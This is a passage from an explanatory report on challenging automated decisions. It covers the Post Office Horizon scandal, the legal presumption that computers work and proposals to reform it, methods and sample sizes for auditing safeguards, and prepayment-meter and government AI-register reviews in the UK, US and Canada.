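The government had still not given Civio the code at the end of 2025, more than three months after the ruling, according to Civio's *Management Report 2025*, which lists enforcing the judgment as a goal for 2026. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, August 2026) describes how Civio was preparing new requests to other agencies and recording how they resisted the ruling. It does not mention the ministry delivering BOSCO's code, and the timeline in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* lists nothing after the judgment.

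So no one has published an analysis of the code that could confirm the two errors or reveal others. The delay is not unusual in Spain, where Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that central government had ignored between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level. A court that orders disclosure should set a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

Civio found both errors without the code, so an affected person or adviser shouldn't wait for it before challenging a decision. The written specification, a few test cases and complaints from applicants can expose a wrong rule. The code is most useful for finding errors that nobody has complained about.

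### Full release, partial release or a confidential expert

Civio asked the court for the whole program or, failing that, only the part of the code that makes the decision. A third possibility is to let an independent expert inspect everything under a duty of secrecy.

| | Full release | Partial release | Confidential inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees what | The requester or the public sees all the code | The requester sees the decision rules, specification and tests | An expert appointed by a court or regulator sees all the code |
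| Errors it can reveal | Wrong rules and faults anywhere else in the program | Wrong rules, but few faults in how the program fetches or matches data | The same as full release, if the expert has enough time |
| Main weakness | Attackers may study the code too | The operator decides what counts as a decision rule | Everyone else has to trust one expert |
| Best use | Programs that apply public eligibility rules | A quick first step while a court considers the rest | Fraud scores and commercial software |

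Partial release would probably have been enough to find the mistake about widows, but it would not have helped Brandt. The rule that switched her meter was correct, and the fault was in the program that matched payments to accounts. The court would need an expert to inspect that program. In a dispute over €140, the supplier should pay for the inspection unless Brandt has no evidence at all.

An expert who inspects the code in confidence should still publish the conclusions and the test cases. Otherwise the affected person has to take the expert's word instead of the operator's. The expert also needs the version of the code that was running on the day of the decision. If the decision record includes a hash of that version, the expert can confirm that the operator has not handed over a later, corrected one.

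### What the Post Office knew about Horizon

The defendants in the cases that did most to discredit computer evidence in Britain had access to almost no evidence of what the system had done. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built and run by the Fujitsu group. The self-employed subpostmasters who managed the branches had to make up any shortfall it reported. Many paid from their savings, and others went to prison for theft or false accounting.

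In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in a civil case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls on numerous occasions. One of them, the Dalmellington bug, came to light in 2015. A subpostmaster tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash, the screen seemed to freeze, and she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times:

4 × £8,000 − £8,000 = £24,000

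According to the system's figures, £24,000 was missing from the branch. Fujitsu then found 112 similar cases, which had occurred at 88 branches over five years. Staff had corrected most of them at the time, but nobody had identified the common cause.

Fujitsu's engineers could also insert, change or delete transactions in branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had publicly denied for years that they could. In the older version of Horizon, some of the engineers' entries appeared under the subpostmaster's user name. Each engineer would have needed a separate signing key for the record to show who had made an entry. A hash chain alone would not have shown this, because an inserted entry becomes part of the chain like any other.

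Fujitsu and the Post Office kept good records of some Horizon faults but did not show them to the people they accused. Fujitsu had a Known Error Log, which described faults and how to work around them, and the Post Office at first resisted disclosing it in the civil case. In autumn 2010, staff of both companies met to discuss a bug that had affected about 60 branches. They wrote in the meeting notes that news of it could affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's figures. In October 2010, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster whose lawyers had repeatedly asked for information about Horizon's faults. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office reported hearing that minutes of a regular call about Horizon had been shredded.

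The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown on screen as a real loss and leaving the defendant to disprove it.

### The presumption that computers work

Computer evidence became easier to use in English criminal proceedings in 2000. Until then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer-produced document unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had wanted this requirement removed because prosecutions could fail on a technicality. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997.

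Judges now presume that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence, explains that the presumption is rebuttable. If the defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it worked. But a subpostmaster could hardly show this without the Known Error Log, and it was hard to persuade a judge to order the log's disclosure without some sign of a fault.

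Overall accuracy is no better a guide in a trial than in a review. Suppose that in one year people steal from 60 of 10,000 branches, and the software creates a false shortfall at 20 others. It has worked properly at 99.8 per cent of branches. But only branches with a shortfall lead to prosecutions, and among those

20 ÷ (20 + 60) = 25 per cent

of the accused are innocent.

The number of convictions should itself have raised doubts. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports more than 900 between 1999 and 2015 (over 50 a year), compared with 90 in the 11 years before (about eight a year). The increase does not show how much of the harm was due to the presumption, because Horizon arrived at nearly the same time as the repeal.

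Section 69 might not have prevented the Horizon convictions either. In a 1993 shoplifting case, *R v Shephard*, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working, although she was not a computer expert. A Fujitsu employee could probably have given similar assurances about Horizon. Restoring section 69 would therefore achieve little unless the law also specified what evidence was sufficient.

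### Options for reform

In January 2025 the ministry asked whether the presumption was still suitable and what should replace it. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as the output of accounting programs and automated fraud detection. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

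This line is hard to draw. Martin Hale's camera measured his speed correctly but enforced the wrong limit. If the law treated speed cameras like breathalysers, the presumption would still protect that kind of error. A better test is whether the disputed fact depends on a calculation or on a comparison between systems.

Probable Futures, a research project based at Northumbria University, proposed in its response separate levels of scrutiny for complex systems that work with probabilities, partly automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. It also proposed moving the burden of proof to the prosecution. Matching the scrutiny to the technology is sensible, but the motorway cameras were regulated devices that followed fixed rules, so they would presumably have received the least. The level should also depend on whether the system has changed recently and whether it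 relies on data from another system.

Staged disclosure deals more directly with what went wrong at the Post Office. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), written by lawyers and computer scientists at the ministry's request, sets it out. In the first stage, the party relying on the computer evidence discloses the system's known bugs, its audits, and how the organisation controls changes and access. If these documents reveal a relevant problem, in the second stage that party must prove that the problem did not affect the evidence.

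Specific evidence from the other side, such as Brandt's bank statement, should also be enough to start the second stage, because a list of known bugs cannot include those nobody has found. Brandt's supplier did not know about the missing zero when it sued her, and the Dalmellington bug went unrecognised for five years.

### Would trials take longer?

The ministry's main worry is that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could slow cases down, a concern reported in Gazette.ie's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. Computer evidence is now common in fraud and sexual offence cases, and in driving cases, which courts handle in large numbers. Delays matter to victims and witnesses, and to defendants waiting in prison for a trial.

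The delay depends heavily on how the rule works. Suppose prosecutors bring 10,000 cases a year that rely on the same system, and it takes an expert two days to show that the system worked in one case:

Proof in every case: 10,000 × 2 = 20,000 days

With staged disclosure, the operator could prepare one set of documents for all the cases and update it each month. If each update takes five days and 2 per cent of cases reach the second stage:

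12 × 5 + 200 × 2 = 460 days

Even if 20 per cent of cases reached the second stage, the total would be 4,060 days, about a fifth of the first figure. The saving is smaller for a system that produces only a few cases a year, because the preparation is spread over fewer cases.

The ministry also doubts that changing the presumption would have saved the subpostmasters. It blames "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", in a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing. This is a fair point, because prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that could help the defence, and a dishonest organisation may break a new duty too. But under the presumption, the Post Office could win by saying nothing about Horizon's faults. Under staged disclosure, someone would have to sign a list of known bugs, and a court could exclude the evidence if there was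 no list. To hide the Known Error Log, a named person would then have had to make a false statement.

Courts have their own reasons to be cautious about software. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* cites revelations that the courts service in England and Wales covered up a bug in its system that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear.

### The position in December 2026

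The call for evidence closed in April 2025, but the presumption was still in force on 10 March 2026, when the House of Lords debated an amendment on computer evidence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Peers expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. One peer welcomed this but complained that it kept the "absurdity" of presuming computers reliable. Baroness Kidron, who called the plan a "quick fix", asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system.

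In the same debate, Lord Beamish said the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. The convicted subpostmaster has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

In September 2026 the Ministry of Justice was still promising to publish a summary of the responses "in due course", although the Starmer government, which had asked for them, had left office. A defendant preparing for trial in December 2026 should therefore expect the presumption to apply, and should check whether the Criminal Procedure Rules have changed since the spring. It is safest to ask early and in writing for the system's fault log, its change history and a list of everyone who could alter the data. If the prosecution refuses, the judge will at least have a specific request to rule on.

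Changes to the criminal rules would not help someone in Brandt's position, because a claim for an unpaid bill is a civil case. Peers asked the government to consider the Civil Procedure Rules as well. Until the civil rules change, a supplier can hold itself to a stricter standard. Before suing over an unpaid bill, it can compare its ledger with the bank's list of transfers and attach both to the claim, along with a list of any known faults in its payment program.

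## Testing the safeguards and measuring whether they work

Lena Brandt's supplier can disclose only the faults it knows about. It may assume that its emergency credit, disputes team and decision records work, because nobody has yet needed all three at once. An operator or an outside auditor can check whether these safeguards work by deliberately using them before the system goes live and regularly afterwards.

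### Four tests

In a drill, the operator switches the system off on an ordinary working day. The telephone staff should not know the date in advance. Testers with spare meters phone the supplier to report a power cut, and an observer times each case until the meter supplies power again. A drill can expose a fallback that depends on the system it replaces. The drill should continue until the system is running again and has cleared its backlog, because a program that runs two days of missed checks at once could send hundreds of wrong notices.

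An outage drill would not have helped Brandt, whose supplier was never offline. To test what happens when the data are wrong, an auditor plants errors in invented accounts and follows each one from complaint to correction. For example, the auditor credits a test customer's payment to the wrong account, and a tester phones to complain, using a bank statement as evidence. The reviewers don't know which cases are real, but the auditor keeps a list so that every invented case can be removed afterwards.

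Suppose the auditor plants errors in 40 invented cases. The supplier sends a notice in 38 cases, staff record 31 of the resulting calls as objections, reviewers correct 28 ledgers, and the credit reference agency receives 12 corrections. The reviewers corrected 90 per cent of the cases that reached them, but only 30 per cent of the customers had their error fully corrected. The review team could not see this from its own figures. Reviewing the 40 cases at 45 minutes each would take at most 30 hours a month, or 0.4 per cent of the time of a team that handles 10,000 reviews a month.

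The third test is reconstruction. An auditor picks decisions at random and tries to work out from the records alone, without help from the staff who handled the case, what the system did, under which rule and on what data. The sample should come from a list of outcomes, such as the meters that switched to prepayment, because a sample drawn from the decision log cannot include a decision that nobody logged. The auditor then compares each reconstructed decision with an outside source.

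In test appeals, people with an old phone, little mobile data or limited command of the language try to challenge an invented decision that should be overturned. The operator should pay people who actually face these difficulties, because employees playing the part already know how the form works. A second group of confident users gets the same cases. If 18 of the 20 confident users succeed but only 9 of the 20 others do, the appeal route is probably the obstacle. The observer should note where each person gives up.

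The operator should run all four tests before launch and repeat the relevant ones after any significant change.

### Six measures and how they mislead

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead alone |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | Share of flagged cases that are wrong, estimated from an independent random check | The share can halve while the harm doubles: 2% of 10,000 flags is 200 people, but 1% of 40,000 is 400 |
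| Time to restore service | Time from the loss until the person has the service or proof again | If nine homes get power back in an hour and one waits 30 days, the median is one hour |
| Share who challenge | People who object, divided by people who received an adverse decision | A low share can mean good decisions or notices that nobody understood |
| Reversal rate | Decisions changed, divided by challenges decided | It depends on who appeals, and withdrawn cases disappear from it |
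| Repeat errors | Errors with the same cause after the operator declared it fixed | Staff who record every complaint as a new problem will report none |
| Records that cannot be reconstructed | Share of randomly chosen decisions that an auditor cannot rebuild | A wrong decision with a perfect record counts as a success |

Several measures can also improve together while the service gets worse. Suppose a supplier switches 10,000 meters in spring, 200 of them wrongly. Of the 200 households that object, 120 are right, and reviewers restore those 120 meters in four days on average. In summer the supplier replaces its telephone line with an online form. It again switches 10,000 meters, 200 of them wrongly, but only 80 households object, 50 of them rightly. They are good with forms and attach clear evidence, so reviewers need only two days.

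In the reported figures, the share of households that challenge a decision has fallen from 2 to 0.8 per cent, restoration takes half as long, and the reversal rate has risen slightly, from 60 to 63 per cent. But the number of households that were wrongly switched and received no correction has risen from 80 to 150. Only a check of decisions that nobody challenged would reveal this increase.

### How many cases to check

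If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error needs this to be no more than 0.05. When p is small, that gives

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

At an error rate of 5 per cent, 60 cases are enough. England's variable speed cameras activated wrongly about 2,650 times in 6 million, so the auditor would need

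3 ÷ (2,650 ÷ 6,000,000) ≈ 6,800 cases

Brandt's supplier used a sample of 300 to check its meter switches. A sample of that size would have had a 12 per cent chance of including even one wrong activation. The formula also works in reverse. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 cases can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent, which still allows up to 60,000 errors in 6 million activations.

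The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. An auditor who read the camera's log but not the sign's would have approved all 6,800 cases. If auditors recognise half the errors, they need to review twice as many cases.

Checking where errors are most likely is a far more efficient way to find rare faults. Suppose 1 per cent of the activations, or 60,000, happened within ten seconds of a change in the speed limit. Nearly all the wrong activations would be in this group, making up 4.4 per cent of it, and about 70 checks would probably find one. Similar targets include payment references that begin with zero, cases just over a threshold, and the first week after an update. Where both logs are digital, a program can compare every case.

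Targeted checks find only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought of. Random samples can reveal unexpected faults and, unlike targeted checks, give a fair estimate of the overall error rate. An operator therefore needs both and should report the two sets of results separately.

### Ofgem's review of prepayment meters

Ofgem's *Market compliance review* (2026), published on 3 June, combined several kinds of check. Ofgem began the review in January 2023, when suppliers agreed to stop involuntary switches. Suppliers had to reassess the affected customers and commission an independent audit of their procedures. They could resume involuntary switches under the stricter rules only after a second audit confirmed that they were ready.

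After the restart in January 2024, suppliers reported their involuntary installations and remote switches to Ofgem every week. For a sample of accounts, they also submitted system notes, records of attempts to contact the customer, call recordings and body-camera footage from home visits. The footage is a useful check on the notes because an employee can wrongly record that nobody vulnerable lives in a home.

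The reassessment of more than 150,000 accounts found 1,925 (about 1.3 per cent) where the supplier should not have installed a prepayment meter or switched the customer to one. Most resulted from human error or poor quality control, for example when staff ignored a procedure and nothing stopped them. Some suppliers had not recorded a vulnerability that the customer had told them about. Others did not automatically exclude customers who depended on medical equipment, although a later check usually prevented the switch.

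Ofgem concluded that wrongful installations were not widespread, which fairly describes the rate, but the figures leave out some of the companies under most suspicion. British Gas was not in the review because it faced a separate investigation, and Ofgem later moved Utilita and OVO into enforcement cases too. The suppliers also reassessed their own customers, and the compensation bill rose from £5.6 million in May 2025 to £7 million as they found more people to pay. The figure of 1,925 is therefore best read as a minimum for the industry.

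About 46,000 customers received payments, two thirds of them for procedural, data or record-keeping faults that were unlikely to have harmed them. The standard payment for a wrongful installation was £1,000, but suppliers paid an average of about £850, partly because they could not trace everyone.

The review gives no error rate from the weekly samples, so it does not show how much the new rules have reduced wrongful switches. At the old rate of 1.3 per cent, Ofgem would need to examine about 230 accounts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrongful switch.

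### What US agencies report about appeals

Memorandum M-25-21 requires American federal agencies to offer appeals for high-impact AI, and the agencies' public inventories are the main evidence of whether they do. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a count rebuilt from the government's data file in August 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI at 41 agencies, including 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 of the 445 and one in progress for 78. They said an appeal was not applicable or not legally possible for 34, and gave no answer for 317.

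Of the 128 uses with an answer, 16, or one in eight, had an established process. "Sixteen out of 445" is misleading because not all 445 uses had to answer the question. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires an answer only for fully deployed high-impact uses. The count also seems to predate some corrections. It still includes two Microsoft Copilot tools at the Department of Energy as high-impact uses, although the department had reclassified them by April, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. It apparently also lacks the answers that the Department of Veterans Affairs added for its 90 deployed uses.

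Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about managing risk, so early-stage projects do not explain all the gaps.

The answers that agencies did give are hard to interpret. *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, a companion list, shows that two parts of the Department of Homeland Security gave different answers about the same app, Mobile Fortify, which officers use to identify people from a photograph. Customs and Border Protection answered that an appeal process was not applicable, while Immigration and Customs Enforcement reported one in progress. The Social Security Administration wrote "Appeal Precluded by Law" for an identity check run by the company ID.me. Someone who fails that check might still be able to appeal a later refusal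 of benefits, but the inventory has no field for this. The form also covers only whether an appeal process exists, so an agency could truthfully say yes even if it never answered its appeals line.

### Waivers and reclassification

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required safeguard if they determine in writing that the safeguard would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. FedScoop found that most agencies mentioned no waivers. One of the few in use exempts a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, even though the Department of Energy does not class the tool as high-impact.

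An agency can avoid needing a waiver either by meeting the requirements or by deciding that a use is not high-impact, so a low number of waivers doesn't necessarily show compliance. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies decided this for 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact. Many argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings matched entries across two years and found 32 uses that had lost their higher-risk label, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice.

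Some of these choices are probably right, since a general office assistant such as Copilot does not normally decide anyone's benefits, but others need a closer look. FedScoop reports that the health department classified only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general has since called for better classification. Agencies should publish the numbers of reclassified uses and waivers side by side, with reasons for both.

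### Canada's register and the limits of visibility

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) describes it as information for Canadians about where and how the government uses AI. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register and concluded that it offers "visibility without contestability".

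Entries in the register typically describe what a system can do, who built it and what benefits the department expects. They rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the output, how much discretion officials keep or how the system might fail. For example, the entry for a program that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers says it works "when certain criteria are met", but does not discuss problems such as poor image quality. An applicant whose document the program misreads can learn from the register that the program exists, but not how to challenge the result.

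Canadians may still have a right of appeal despite this finding. Das and colleagues studied the register, not how departments handle complaints, and 86 per cent of the systems are for internal use. A separate federal directive requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems. A second version of the register is due by the end of 2026, and the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026) reported "substantial progress" in June. Listing the office that handles challenges to each system would be an easy improvement.

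*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) proposes four questions for judging a register, policy or law: who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the problem. A document that answers only the first two helps the government supervise its systems but does not tell affected people how to get a problem corrected. The paper reports that North Carolina agencies must notify people whom AI may affect, but the framework that sets this duty expressly creates no enforceable right. It also notes that M-25-21 kept its predecessor's requirement for appeals but dropped the one for notice, so an agency can offer an appeal to people who never learn that AI was involved.

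### Scoring contestability

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina et al., 2025) introduces the Contestability Assessment Score, a single number between 0 and 1 for the quality of these safeguards. The operator rates its own system on eight properties, divides each rating by its maximum, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results.

| Property | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 |
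| Who may contest | 0.12 |
| Traceability | 0.12 |
| Safeguards for people who contest | 0.12 |
| Adaptation after challenges | 0.10 |
| Audits | 0.10 |
| Ease of contesting | 0.07 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.07 |

The scoring gives explanations far more weight than a usable appeal. In the researchers' main example, a hospital uses AI to help diagnose chest X-rays. Patients have no formal appeal, and nobody tells them that they can contest a result, yet the system scores 0.551. A package of easy improvements, including a formal appeal process, raises the score only to 0.622. A system with perfect explanations and logs would score 0.49 (0.30 + 0.12 + 0.07) even if nobody were allowed to challenge it and it scored zero on everything else.

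The score also doesn't measure whether challenges succeed or how long they take. The researchers' formal definition of contestability includes the lowest success rate of any group, but none of the eight scored properties measures it. An operator could fill this gap with its test appeals, using the nine successes out of 20 rather than the 18. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and may not suit every field.

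The scale is still useful as a checklist before launch, when there are no real challenges to measure. Its ten items on ease of contesting include access in several languages, fee waivers and fixed deadlines. It also covers the subject more fully than some official questionnaires. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) found that the assessment tools of Canada and New South Wales contained only a few questions on contestability. An operator should set a minimum score for each property instead of adding the scores up, so that a good explanation cannot make up for the lack of an appeal.

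### Who has to act on the results

A test is useful only if someone has to act when the system fails it. One named senior person should be responsible for the whole decision, from the first input to the last correction. Nobody had that responsibility for HMRC's Child Benefit checks. That person should see the test results and all six measures every month. AMO's *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, a trade body's summary of a July 2026 exercise with energy companies and AI experts, reports a similar principle that people and organisations remain accountable however much they automate, and should examine the outcomes of decisions as well as the model's performance. The exercise dealt mainly with investment decisions, but the principle applies at least as strongly to cutting off a household.

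The senior owner should approve any change that could affect whom the system flags, what information they receive or how long they wait. This includes a new threshold, a longer data search, a different order of checks and a rewritten letter, but not a corrected spelling mistake. The request should list the tests the operator will repeat before the change takes effect.

Someone on every shift also needs the authority to stop the system from taking adverse action. The operator should set the triggers beforehand, for example three confirmed errors with the same cause in a week, or twice the usual number of calls. Stopping the system must leave existing services running, and an employee who stops it in good faith should not face a penalty if it turns out to have been working correctly. After a stop, the senior owner decides in writing when to restart the system.

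These powers may be worthless if a supplier controls the software. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72 per cent of deployed federal uses for which agencies described the development. The contract should therefore include at least these terms:

| Subject | What the supplier must do | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Provide complete logs in a usable format, including after the contract ends | Errors may surface years later |
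| Fault reports | Report suspected faults within one working day, including those found at other customers | The operator can stop the system before more people lose out |
| Changes | Give notice of a new version and keep the old one available | Reviewers may have to rerun an old decision |
| Expert help | Supply an engineer to reviewers, ombudsmen and courts at an agreed price, and allow confidential inspection | The operator's own staff may be unable to explain the result |
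| Stopping | Let the operator switch off automatic action without permission or a fee | Nobody has to negotiate while people are losing services |

Government standard terms may not cover all of this. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) describes an AI clause from the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. The clause became mandatory on 19 October and requires contractors to provide documentation and testing methods on request, but it ties this duty to "unbiased AI principles". An agency that wants fault reports and an expert witness should ask for them separately.

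Stricter terms can raise prices or put suppliers off. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, warned that parts of the American clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. An operator can reduce this problem by demanding the full terms only for systems that make or shape adverse decisions. A small water company may have too little bargaining power to get the terms even for those systems, but several companies can buy together, or their regulator can publish standard terms.
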